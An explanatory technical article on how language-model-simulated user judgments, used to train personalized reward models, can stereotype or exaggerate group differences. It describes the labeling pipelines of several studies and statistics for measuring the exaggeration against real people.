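# Stereotyped and Exaggerated Preferences in Profile-Conditioned Synthetic Judgments

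## From a user profile to a personalized reward model

In a profile-conditioned synthetic judgment, a language model plays a person described in a developer's profile and chooses which of two answers to a question that person would prefer. The profile can be a few demographic facts or a whole life story. Developers of chat assistants use large numbers of these choices to train personalized reward models, which score answers according to a particular user's tastes. The method is cheap and fast. Its main known weakness is that simulated users tend to be more typical of their groups than real people are. For instance, simulated liberals and conservatives differ on many questions far more than real ones do.

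### One user, one label

Diane, an invented user, is 58, lives in Texas and goes to church most Sundays. Her brother has not spoken to her since they divided their late mother's belongings, and she asks an assistant whether to invite him to Thanksgiving. There are two candidate answers. Answer A urges forgiveness and suggests she talk to her pastor first. Answer B suggests a short letter that mentions the quarrel and sets one condition for the visit.

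A real Diane could read both answers and pick one. To generate a synthetic judgment instead, the developer writes a one- or two-sentence profile of Diane, who need not exist, and puts it in a prompt with the question and the two answers. The prompt instructs a language model, acting as a simulated user, to choose as she would. If the model outputs A, the developer stores the profile and the question with A as the "chosen" answer and B as the "rejected" one. That record is a preference label, and a training set may hold more than a million of them.

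A preference label records only that one answer was judged better than the other. Both may be good or both bad, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The label also omits the reason for the choice. Someone who picks answer A may like what it recommends, or only its tone, which *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh et al., 2025) calls the problem of preference attribution. A simulated user may also pick A because the profile contains "churchgoing" and the answer contains "pastor". Anything in a prompt that signals group membership is an identity cue, and a single label cannot show whether the cue determined the choice.

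### From labels to a score

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, r, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Nobody can write down the correct number for advice about a family quarrel, so developers infer it from comparisons. The usual link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

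The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If r(A) = 1.2 and r(B) = 0.4, the difference is 0.8, and the model predicts that the user will pick A with probability σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)) ≈ 0.69. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability, so a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other answers.

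Training uses the formula in reverse, to fit scores to labels. It adjusts the model to reduce the loss on each label, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the scores above, a label in favor of A gives a loss of 0.37 and a label in favor of B gives a loss of 1.17, so an unexpected label moves the scores more. If many labels concern this same comparison and 69 percent of them favor A, a flexible enough model will settle at a difference of about 0.8. The difference in reward thus depends on how often the labels favor A, and labels that overstate a preference lead the model to overstate it too.

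Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the assistant generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original assistant. In best-of-n sampling, which involves no further training, the assistant drafts n answers and the system shows the user the highest-scoring one. Either way, a mistake in the reward model affects the advice Diane reads.

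### Three ways to make the score personal

An ordinary reward model pools everyone's labels. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question on which 51 percent of users prefer one answer and 49 percent the other. Always giving the majority's answer disappoints 49 percent of users every time, while picking answers in proportion to their popularity disappoints everyone about half the time. Avoiding both outcomes requires knowing something about the user before choosing an answer, and personalized reward models differ mainly in where they get that information.

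A developer can personalize a reward model by adding a user profile to its input, so that the score depends on the question, the answer and the profile. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) trained a model of this kind on 10,000 pairs in which the chosen answer came from a language model that had the profile and the rejected answer from one that did not. This design is attractive because it works even for a user who has never chosen between answers. It is also the design most exposed to stereotyping, because the profile may be the model's only information about the user.

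Demographic details alone seem to do little to help a model predict a person's preferences. Ryan and colleagues gave three language models the demographic details of real participants in PRISM, an international collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and had the models predict which answers those participants preferred. The models were right 54 to 55 percent of the time with the details and 52 to 54 percent without them, where chance is 50 percent. The largest model did not improve. The benchmark is hard because it keeps only pairs on which automatic judges disagree, but the improvement is still small. The side effects of adding demographics are also hard to predict. When *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) placed demographic descriptions in front of five reward models, two became more likely to reward stereotyped text, two barely changed and one became less likely to.

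A user's past choices are another source of information about their preferences. In FSPO (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025), the model predicts a user's next comparison from several earlier ones in its input. Ten two-way choices can distinguish at most 2^10, or 1,024, kinds of user, which is coarse but tied to the individual. In one variant, the model first writes a description of the user from those choices and then relies on it to make the prediction. This description is also a profile, but it is based on what the user did. SynthesizeMe (Ryan and colleagues) works similarly and tests inferences about a user against choices that were set aside.

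Inferring a user's preferences easily goes wrong. The two key difficulties, according to *P-GenRM* (2026), are noise in the inferred preferences and the scarcity of feedback from new users. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models performed worse with a user's history simply pasted into the input than without it.

The remaining design represents each user by a learned list of numbers, called a user vector. Barreto and colleagues first train a model on many people's choices to describe every answer by a set of features. A user's reward for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that user's weight for the feature. Suppose there are two features, roughly warmth and practicality (real learned features have no such names), and that answer A has the values 0.9 and 0.2 and answer B has 0.3 and 0.8. If Diane's weights are 2 and 1, the reward is 2.0 for A and 1.4 for B,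 and she should prefer A with probability 0.65. If her weights were swapped, B would have the higher reward by the same margin. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the weights need fitting, which is a small and well-understood statistical problem. About 30 choices were enough in their experiments, but the users were artificial, and each one simply liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length.

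The personal part of a reward model has been harder to find in real people. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal remainder. They tested this on choices by 200 real users, with a median of 225 pairs each. Removing the personal remainders changed accuracy on new pairs by less than 0.1 percentage points. On an artificial population with planted preferences, the same method reached 91 percent accuracy with each user's own weights, compared with 52 percent for a single set fitted to everyone. The method can therefore recover strong individual differences, although Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that it may have missed differences that were weaker or encoded differently.

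Personalization may start to work when simulated labels replace real ones, and part of the reason may be that simulated users differ from each other more sharply than real people do.

### Why developers simulate users at all

The obvious reason to use labels from a language model is money. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. Human labels are also slow to collect. A small contract with a data vendor, at around $500,000, might deliver them in weekly batches over six weeks.

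Personalization makes the shortage worse because it needs many labels from the same person. In the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built from real conversations, the median user supplied 7 preference pairs in one source and 22 in the other. Simulated users have no such limit, which is why Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences. In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) also wanted a test that others could repeat, since the people behind an existing dataset are not available to judge each new model's answers.

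Privacy is also a reason to use invented profiles instead of real users' data. *RLTHF* (2025) describes companies that adapt models for business customers but may not see all of the customers' data, so only the customers' own experts can label it. A file of what a real Diane has asked about her brother is at least as sensitive.

There is also a statistical argument for having many users. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound on how much a reward model's training error can differ from its error on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never falls to zero, however many labels each rater provides. With a fixed number of labels, it is tightest when each label comes from a newly drawn rater. Simulation can supply thousands of raters at almost no cost, but the result assumes that raters are drawn at random from the people the model will serve, and simulated raters are not.

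Synthetic labels can still be useful despite these problems. In a controlled study by Singh and colleagues, real people preferred the answers of a model trained on synthetic preferences to unpersonalized answers 70 percent of the time. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data have low noise and high bias. Adding more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a larger synthetic dataset only makes the reward model predict the biased preferences with more confidence.

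### Right direction, wrong size

Simulated users can exaggerate the difference between two groups while getting its direction right, which makes the bias easy to miss. Suppose that 60 percent of churchgoing women in Texas would prefer the answer that mentions a pastor, compared with 45 percent of women there who do not attend church. The group gap, the difference between the two shares, is 15 points. If the simulated shares are 95 and 20 percent, the direction is correct but the gap is 75 points. Comparing only what most real and most simulated churchgoers prefer would not reveal the error. Yet under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60 percent share corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41, and a 95 percent share to one of 2.94.

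Those shares are invented, but real models show the same pattern. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four language models the demographic details of real survey respondents and compared the simulated answers with the human ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest group was 2.3 times the human gap on American social attitudes and 2.5 times on values across 63 countries. Some of that difference may be chance, because each question had only about 100 simulated respondents and the distance between extremes widens when groups are small. Chance is a poor explanation for the largest cases, some of which appear below.

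Simulations can also get the direction of a difference wrong. In the same comparison, the group that ranked highest in the simulation was not the highest among real people in 50 percent of the American cases and 72 percent of the international ones. Other simulated effects are too small or missing. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), which covers published findings about behavior and not only demographic gaps, reports that half of the simulated results showed no effect or the opposite effect where the human study had found one. In one task on how comfortable people think they are compared with their peers, the simulated difference had the right direction but was 0.63 points, compared with 1.71 in humans. Exaggeration therefore needs to be measured for each question rather than assumed.

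### What "stereotype" can mean

People use "stereotype" to mean three different things, and a developer who finds one of them in a set of labels should know which it is.

A stereotype can reflect a true average difference between groups. For example, Americans' political views correlate with their opinions on whether men should be the earners and women should look after the home. In the survey data of Chen and colleagues, political views account for about 10 percent of the variation in answers, so a simulation that erased this difference would be wrong.

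It can mean an exaggerated difference. In the simulated answers to that same question, political views accounted for 60 to 69 percent of the variation. The simulated groups disagree on a subject that does divide real groups, but politics largely determines their answers. A simulation is a caricature if its groups differ more than real groups do, or if the members of a group are more alike than real members are.

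It can also mean a false difference. When asked whether the government or people themselves should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points, while simulated respondents differed by 74. Reversing the order of two groups also counts as a false difference.

The line between an exaggerated difference and a false one is partly a convention, since two large groups of people are rarely exactly alike. Chen and colleagues count a split as spurious when the human gap is at most 10 points and the simulated gap is at least 25. The distinction still matters in practice because shrinking an exaggerated difference can in principle bring it to its measured size, but shrinking can't correct a difference that is reversed.

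A true difference between groups needs no correction at the group level, but it can still produce a wrong label for an individual. If 60 percent of women like Diane prefer answer A, 40 percent do not, and Diane may be one of them, perhaps because she has already talked to her pastor. Predicting her choice from her group, when the prediction should rest on evidence about her, is a demographic shortcut even if the group statistics are accurate.

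## How profile-conditioned preference labels are produced

To produce labels like Diane's in bulk, developers write profiles, choose questions, generate two answers to each question and obtain a choice between them. Most then filter the choices, or edit the profiles until the choices look consistent. Exaggeration can enter at each step, usually through a decision made for a good reason. PERSONA (Castricato et al., 2024), an early pipeline, relies on GPT-4. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but later developers still borrow PERSONA's prompts.

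### Writing the profiles

Castricato and colleagues wanted 1,586 profiles that together resemble the US population. Standard census tables show little about how attributes combine, and drawing each attribute separately would create people such as a child with a salary of several hundred thousand dollars, so they started from individual responses to the American Community Survey. They added personality scores drawn from published frequencies and quirks from a hand-compiled list, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended fields such as lifestyle. GPT-4 also checked for contradictions, which removed about 8.5 percent of the profiles. One finished profile describes a retired manager, a 73-year-old Democrat who was born in the Philippines, gardens, and often gestures while she speaks.

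Survey records preserve real combinations of attributes, which limits stereotyping. The details GPT-4 adds lack this safeguard, and when it filters out contradictory profiles, it may also remove some that are only unusual.

Singh and colleagues started their FSPO profiles from only an age, a place and a gender. They generated 30 profiles for each combination, 1,500 in total. Their published samples include a Swiss man who works as a financial analyst and an Asian woman whose paintings reflect her cultural heritage. These two show how easily an occupation follows from a place of origin, though a few samples cannot represent all 1,500 profiles.

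Profiles can also come from real people's descriptions of themselves. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings et al., 2025) uses the profiles of 1,500 participants in PRISM, an international collection of chatbot ratings. One participant, a woman aged 18 to 24 who was born in Hong Kong and lives in Canada, writes that she tries to be kind and honest and wants straightforward feedback from an assistant. Her statement is evidence about her as an individual, but the labeling model is also given her ethnicity, religion and birthplace.

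Dey, Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *GRAVITY*, inferred the beliefs of 400 real Amazon customers, 100 each from the United States, Brazil, India and Japan, to personalize book descriptions for them. They wrote 150 statements based on theories of culture and on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. GPT-4o then used each customer's reviews, age, gender and country to infer whether that person supported, opposed or was neutral toward each statement. One statement is that men make better political leaders than women. Someone's reviews of thrillers contain little evidence about that, so gender and country are the obvious substitutes. Demographic assumptions can therefore shape the profile before there are any answers to compare.

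Developers often leave it unclear whom their profiles should represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker et al., 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used synthetic profiles, published between 2023 and April 2025. Only 35 percent discussed whether the profiles were representative, and 43 percent aimed at an undifferentiated "general population". In 60 percent, real users would be unlikely to have the interaction studied with a language model. Gender was the most common demographic attribute, followed by age and by race or ethnicity, but about half of the papers named none in their main text. The review covers leading AI conferences and papers with "persona" in the title or abstract, so practice elsewhere may differ.

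Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist that starts with the task and the target population, then covers the source of the profiles and whether the setting resembles real use. Measuring exaggeration also requires a target population, because the simulated gap between groups must be compared with the real one.

### Matching profiles with questions

Castricato and colleagues took their questions from PRISM but paired them with profiles at random. PRISM's participants had chosen their own topics, so a conversation's topic carried information about the person. If mostly churchgoers ask about forgiveness, a model can learn to give religious advice to anyone who raises the subject. Random pairing also assigns Diane's question about her brother to a 23-year-old atheist, so a model has to use the profile to tell their preferences apart.

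Under random pairing, many profiles contain nothing relevant to the question. One published profile describes a 10-year-old girl and includes the entry "Too young to have political views". A model simulating her may still have to choose between two answers about politics. When a profile contains no direct evidence, the model can extrapolate only from age, religion and ethnicity.

Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 of 8,011 questions after removing very short ones and those that GPT-4 did not consider controversial. This filtering makes sense for a test of differing opinions, but it means that the disagreement in the dataset doesn't show how much people disagree about everyday requests.

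Singh and colleagues divided their questions into general ones, which anyone might ask, and ones specific to a trait, such as an elderly person asking about retirement or a woman asking about breast cancer screening. Real users ask trait-specific questions, but these questions act as a second identity cue. A model trained on the labels can then learn to infer the user's group from the topic, which random pairing was meant to prevent.

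### Writing two answers

In PERSONA, GPT-4 first answers the question without seeing the profile. A second prompt tells it to take the user's point of view and explain where the answer does and does not suit that person, quoting the profile. A third prompt tells it to revise the answer based on this critique. For Diane, the first answer might recommend a calm conversation with her brother, and the revision might add forgiveness and a pastor. The revised answer is then labeled as chosen and the original as rejected.

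Castricato and colleagues assumed that the user would always prefer the answer rewritten to "reflect the user's values", so no real or simulated user chose between the two answers to produce the label. They then tested this assumption with a role-playing judge, which agreed 96 percent of the time. Since GPT-4 served as both writer and judge, that figure mainly measures how reliably GPT-4 picks the answer that fits its own prediction of what the user wants. A real Diane might prefer the original, but this procedure would still label the rewrite as preferred.

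The rewriting prompts contain two further instructions that affect the labels. The first tells the model to stay subtle and not mention the user's attributes, which should keep the crudest stereotypes out of the text, though it may not be enough. When Castricato and colleagues later had models write personalized answers for their benchmark, a GPT-4o judge rated about a third of them as unsubtle. The second instruction says that the user dislikes long answers and that the revision must be shorter than the original. If the model complies, the chosen answer is nearly always the shorter one, and a reward model could predict most of the labels from length without using the profile.

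Singh and colleagues ask a model to list different viewpoints on a question and then answer from each one separately, instead of writing an answer for a particular user. For a question about learning to cook, one answer is to watch a YouTube video, which they describe as better suited to someone younger and more comfortable with technology. Other answers suggest a recipe book or a cooking class, which may suit older people or those with more time or money.

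Viewpoints are used to make the answers more varied. Ten answers from a small model to the same question had an average similarity of 0.94, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Adding viewpoints reduced this to 0.78, and combining viewpoints with several different models reduced it to 0.71. A judge can express an unusual preference only if the answers include an unusual option, so variety helps limit exaggeration.

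The cooking example also shows how labels can become stereotyped. The viewpoints don't mention age, but the labeling model can easily associate one with older people and then assign the recipe book to every simulated 70-year-old. Many of the sample viewpoints are types of people, such as a student backpacker, a digital nomad and a family with children for budget travel in Europe. Matching a profile to the nearest type is simpler than working out what the individual would like. For studying, however, the viewpoints include a visual learner and someone who prefers group sessions, which reveal little about age or origin.

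A stricter design generates the answers before the users exist. Eldagla and colleagues built an artificial population with planted preferences and had a model write pairs of answers that differ in a single concept. All users draw on the same pool of answers. Because no answer was written for a particular user, a reward model cannot succeed by spotting the tailored one. The users in that test were lists of weights, but the same kind of pool would work with profiles.

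### Recording the choice

Shenfeld and colleagues needed many people's opinions on the same pair of answers to learn the shared features of their reward factorization, a user-vector method. PRISM has almost no such overlap because each participant wrote their own prompts, so the researchers kept the real profiles and simulated the choices. For each of 2,262 controversial prompts, they took an answer from PRISM and had a model revise it for a randomly drawn participant, using prompts adapted from PERSONA. GPT-4o then chose between the two versions on behalf of 50 randomly drawn participants. This produced about 110,000 labels, or 3 percent of all possible combinations of participant and answer pair.

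This improves on assuming the outcome, since most of the 50 judges are not the person for whom the answer was revised, and they can prefer the original. However, to isolate personal taste, the judging prompt includes the instruction "Don't focus on which response is better in general". Real people often choose an answer because it is clearer or more accurate, and these shared reasons make groups' preferences more alike. A simulated user who sets them aside has little to judge by except the profile, so the instruction probably widens the differences between groups.

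Language models also tend to favor an answer because of its position, so both teams show each pair in both orders. Singh and colleagues discard the pair if the choice changes with the order. Shenfeld and colleagues average the two results, which records a changed choice as a tie. This difference affects how extreme the labels are. A choice that changes with the order is often a close one, and discarding close choices makes users seem to have strong opinions about everything. Averaging keeps the information that a user was nearly indifferent.

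Dey and colleagues used a rule instead of a judge to assign labels. For each of the 150 statements, GPT-4o wrote three pairs of short scenes, with one scene in each pair illustrating the statement and the other contradicting it. If a customer supposedly supports the statement, the illustrating scene is labeled as chosen in all three pairs. If the customer opposes it, the labels are reversed, and if the customer is neutral, the pairs are left out. A single mistaken inference can thus produce three labels that show no uncertainty, and the labels don't record moderate opinions. The labels for reading tastes have a similar bias toward contrast, because they set a customer's favorite genres against the three genres least similar to the top favorite.

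It is uncertain how much the inferred values add beyond demographics. Dey and colleagues also trained a model on answer pairs that GPT-4o had written from age, gender and country alone. GPT-4o, judging in the role of the customers, preferred that model's book descriptions to the originals 79 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for the full method. Among Brazilian customers, the demographics-only version did slightly better. Since the judge was also given the customers' demographics, it may have favored stereotyped descriptions, and real readers never compared the two versions.

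Some recent pipelines derive preferences from a simulated conversation instead of a single choice. In *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), one model plays the user, another answers, and a third adds noise to the user's messages. The developers can also hide parts of the profile, to imitate how little an assistant usually knows. Hiding an identity cue prevents the simulation from relying on it. The noise does less to reduce exaggeration, because changes such as spelling errors make the text look more human but leave any stereotyped opinions in place.

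*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes a stricter separation of roles. The simulated user never sees the candidate answers, and three judges from different laboratories decide which preferences each message reveals, without knowing the correct values. This stops one model from writing an answer and then approving it. The pipeline selects its 250 profiles by repeatedly adding the one farthest from those already chosen. This ensures variety but favors unusual profiles, so the differences among them should not be used to estimate how much real users differ.

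### Making the choices steady

A short profile leaves many preferences unspecified. If it doesn't include dietary preferences, a simulated user may prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next. A model cannot learn a user's taste from contradictory labels, so Singh and colleagues edit the profile until the contradictions stop. GPT-4o reads the profile and a pair of answers. If the profile is sufficient to choose between them, it picks an answer. If not, it picks one at random and adds a sentence to the profile that would lead a future judge to the same choice. After many such rounds, the judge relabels all the pairs using the finished profile. Through this process, the profile of a 53-year-old travel writer from North America gained an interest in van life, a concern about fast food and a taste for dark humor.

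They measured the effect by having GPT-4o repeat the same choices ten times each and calculating the entropy of the labels. For a choice between two answers, where p is the probability of picking the first, entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy of a choice is 0 when the choice is always the same and about 0.69 nats (natural-logarithm units) when both options are equally likely. Editing the profiles lowered the average from 0.64 to 0.13 nats. If all pairs were alike, that would be a change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward difference between the two options would grow from about 0.7 to 3.5. No human figure is available for the same pairs, but people do change their minds about podcasts and dinner recipes, and 97 percent is a high level of certainty for such choices.

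Simulated choices can be steady without being stereotyped, however. Suppose again that 60 percent of women like Diane would prefer the answer that mentions a pastor. If GPT-4o classifies the profile as insufficient, a coin toss decides each simulated woman's preference, and half prefer each answer. Each woman now has a steady preference, but they differ from one another, as real women do. The share who prefer the pastor answer is 50 percent, slightly below the true 60 percent. If GPT-4o instead treats "churchgoing" as sufficient, nearly all of them prefer that answer.

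The procedure therefore adds individuality where the model finds no evidence, but leaves the exaggeration in place where the model treats an identity cue as evidence. Singh and colleagues argue that random additions let a profile represent any pattern of choices, including patterns the language model would not have come up with. They are right that this is possible, but how often it happens depends on how readily the model classifies a profile as insufficient, and a model with strong stereotypes will do so less often.

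The team also compared the simulated users with each other and regenerated data when the users disagreed too much, so that what a model learned from one user would help with the next. This limits how much the simulated users can differ. A developer with human data could set the limit at the level of disagreement among real people.

### What human raters have checked

Castricato and colleagues recruited 80 people to check whether GPT-4 could play its roles. Each participant received one of 20 profiles and imitated that person while choosing between answers to ten questions. The researchers told participants that the person might not exist and asked them to choose the answer that someone with those attributes would prefer. Four participants imitated each profile, and the majority of three decided the human answer.

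The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters agree on 85 percent of choices and would agree on 50 percent by guessing, kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Kappa between GPT-4 and the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, a range usually described as substantial agreement.

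This result shows that GPT-4 and the participants had similar expectations about such people, but not that the expectations were correct. If everyone assumes that a retired churchgoer wants religious advice, agreement will be high whether or not retired churchgoers want it. The task was also fairly easy, because one answer in each pair had been revised to suit the profile, and participants could do well by recognizing the revised answer. Shenfeld and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as evidence of a high correlation with human preferences when they explain their own simulated labels.

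Plausibility checks can make a dataset more stereotyped. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), human raters judged whether generated preferences were fit for training. They were to mark a preference as unusable if it was inconsistent with the profile, and to count a weak connection to the profile against it. This kind of check removes nonsensical preferences, but it can also reject a churchgoer's preference never to take a family quarrel to her pastor, even though examples like hers are the ones most needed to train a personalized model.

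Dey and colleagues came closer to a real test. They asked 120 people in four countries for their opinions on ten statements, had GPT-4o infer their opinions on other statements, and showed each person five of the inferences. The participants agreed with 84 percent of them, but they saw the inferred opinion before responding, which may have encouraged agreement. The result also does not carry over to the 400 Amazon customers, because their profiles are based on book reviews and demographics, while GPT-4o's inferences about the participants were based on ten opinions each person had stated.

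A direct test compares a simulated user with the person it simulates. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), simulated judges without information about the rater matched that rater's verdict 45 percent of the time on harmlessness and 50 percent on helpfulness, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Giving the judges examples of the rater's earlier judgments raised agreement to 48 and 51 percent. Corrected for chance in the same way, these results range from about 0.18 to 0.27. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison with PERSONA, but predicting a real person's judgments is clearly harder than agreeing about an imaginary person's.

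Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran such a comparison on a larger scale. They invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four assistants without knowing which was which, and had GPT-4o simulate each participant in the same experiment. The simulated users ranked the assistants in broadly the same order as the real ones. But they predicted an individual's judgments far less accurately than that person's own consistency would allow, and they were much more alike than real users. Simulated labels may therefore be good enough to choose between two assistants but still be poor training data for a personalized reward model, which depends on individual judgments.

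### Results with real users

Singh and colleagues tested their model's personalized answers on 50 real people, spread evenly across genders and continents. Each participant first chose between answers to nine questions. The model used those choices to personalize its answers to 11 more questions, which the participant then compared with another model's answers. Participants preferred the personalized answers 68 percent of the time over those of the original base model and 72 percent of the time over those of a baseline fine-tuned on the same dataset. The researchers kept the answers similar in length and format, which rules out some trivial explanations for the preference.

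The study supports using the simulated data for training, but it provides little evidence about whether individual labels are accurate. The model received no demographic profile at test time. Part of its advantage may also be unrelated to personalization. In an earlier test on simulated users, a model trained on the same kind of labels without any personal information beat the base model 72 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the personalized model. The human study had no equivalent comparison. Kirk and colleagues made one with real people and real labels, and found that adapting a model to the individual improved only slightly on training with everyone's preferences together.

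The choice of questions limits the conclusion further. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out value-laden topics and kept to recommendations, such as what to do on a weekend in San Francisco. They reasoned that amplified biases would do little harm there, and they acknowledge that their method has no safeguard for political uses. Shenfeld and colleagues simulated choices on controversial questions, but their human study used a separate dataset about style, such as whether answers were formal or informal, long or short. The participants, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Harvard and MIT, preferred the personalized answers 67 percent of the time. The evidence from real users therefore covers tastes and style but not the labels most exposed to stereotyping, which concern religion, family and politics.

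### Design choices and their risks

Most of these decisions solve a real problem, so a developer who reverses one needs another solution to that problem.

| Design choice | Used by | Reason | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build profiles from individual survey records | Castricato and colleagues | Keeps real combinations of attributes | Model-written details and contradiction checks still favor typical people |
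| Build profiles from age, place and gender | Singh and colleagues | Covers many groups cheaply | Occupation and tastes follow from the group |
| Infer values from reviews and demographics | Dey and colleagues | Gives a fuller profile without a survey | Demographics decide where the reviews contain no evidence |
| Pair profiles and questions at random | Castricato and colleagues | Stops a model from guessing the user from the topic | Many profiles contain nothing relevant, which leaves only identity cues |
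| Rewrite an answer for the user and mark it as chosen | Castricato and colleagues | Guarantees a contrast and needs no judge | No user can ever prefer the generic answer |
| Write answers from different viewpoints | Singh and colleagues | Makes the answers more varied | The judge matches types of people to profiles |
| Tell the judge to disregard general quality | Shenfeld and colleagues | Isolates personal taste | Removes the reasons that different groups share |
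| Discard choices that change with the order | Singh and colleagues | Removes position bias | Removes close choices, which averaging would keep |
| Add random preferences to an incomplete profile | Singh and colleagues | Makes choices consistent and users more individual | Makes users too certain and can erase true group differences |
| Have people check whether preferences fit the profile | *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* | Catches contradictions and nonsense | Rejects people who are unlike their group |

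## Measuring exaggeration against real people

Measuring how much simulated judgments exaggerate group differences requires comparing them with real people's answers to the same questions. The comparison needs more than one number, because simulated groups can be too far apart, their members can be too much alike, or both. The usual measures come from survey research, where people mostly answer on a scale, but they also work for choices between two answers.

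### Gap, spread and variance share

Suppose equal numbers of churchgoers and non-churchgoers rate, on a 7-point scale, how much they would welcome religious advice from an assistant. Among real people, churchgoers average 4.5 and non-churchgoers average 3.5, a gap of 1 point. The standard deviation within each group is 1.5 points.

The group gap ratio is the simulated gap divided by the human gap. The within-group spread ratio is the simulated standard deviation within groups divided by the human one. Both are 1 in a faithful simulation, and a negative gap ratio means that the simulation has reversed the order of the groups. With more than two groups, the standard deviation of the group averages can replace the gap.

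The variance share, η² (eta squared), combines the gap and the spread:

η² = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

For two equal groups, the variance between them is the square of half the gap, here 0.5² = 0.25. The variance within them is 1.5² = 2.25. Group membership thus accounts for 0.25 / 2.5 = 0.10, or 10 percent, of the variation in human answers. Chen and colleagues compute the same share for simulated answers and subtract:

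Δη² = η²(model) − η²(human)

They call this difference the stereotyping index. It is positive when group membership explains more of the simulated answers than of the human ones. Different errors can produce a positive index, as the example shows:

| Simulated answers | Gap ratio | Spread ratio | η² | Δη² | Total spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as human | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Gap doubled to 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.31 | +0.21 | 1.14 |
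| Spread cut to 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gap doubled and spread cut | 2 | 0.33 | 0.80 | +0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gap and spread both halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |

Cutting the spread raises η² more than doubling the gap does, even though both group averages are still correct. When the gap and the spread shrink together, the index is zero, although the simulation is wrong about both. The reason is that η² depends only on the size of the gap relative to the spread:

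η²(model) / (1 − η²(model)) = (gap ratio / spread ratio)² × η²(human) / (1 − η²(human))

Any report of η² should therefore include the gap ratio and the spread ratio. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives all three for Democrats and Republicans. On one survey, the model Qwen3.8-27B had a gap ratio of 1.84 and a spread ratio of 0.91, so most of its excess η² came from the gap. GPT-6.1-Sol had ratios of 2.23 and 0.41, so the gap and the spread contributed about equally.

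Two other common statistics also mix gap and spread. One is the total standard deviation, which pools everyone regardless of group. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports that simulations from demographic profiles had 0.70 times the total spread of the real participants. A ratio near 0.70 does not rule out strong exaggeration, because the table gives 0.71 for groups that are twice as far apart as real ones and have a third of the internal variety.

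The other measure is the standardized gap, which is the gap between the groups divided by the standard deviation. In the example, it is 0.67 among the real people and rises to 2.0 when only the spread shrinks, so the groups seem to have moved apart even though the gap between them is unchanged. Dividing both the real and the synthetic gap by the human standard deviation avoids this.

Measuring exaggeration relative to human variance can change which of two models looks worse. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built simulated users from 31 attributes of real Europeans. The attributes explained 73 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 70 percent in Gemini 2.5 Flash's, compared with 19 percent for the people themselves. But GPT-5-mini's answers varied less overall than Gemini's, so the variance explained by the attributes, as a fraction of the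 total human variance, was 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini.

### Why models can both flatten and exaggerate

Critics of simulated respondents say that identity prompts flatten groups and also push models toward caricature. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) lists both complaints in its summary of earlier research. Usually both are correct, since a simulation can understate how much answers vary within each group and still overstate the difference between groups. If all simulated churchgoers answer 5 and all others answer 3, the simulation has flattened each group, and it has also exaggerated the difference between them if the real group averages are less than two points apart.

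Chen and colleagues describe their high variance shares as the opposite of flattening. The shares alone do not support that, because flattening each group is enough to raise η² from 0.10 to 0.50 in the example. Their separate finding that the gap was also too large is better evidence of exaggeration.

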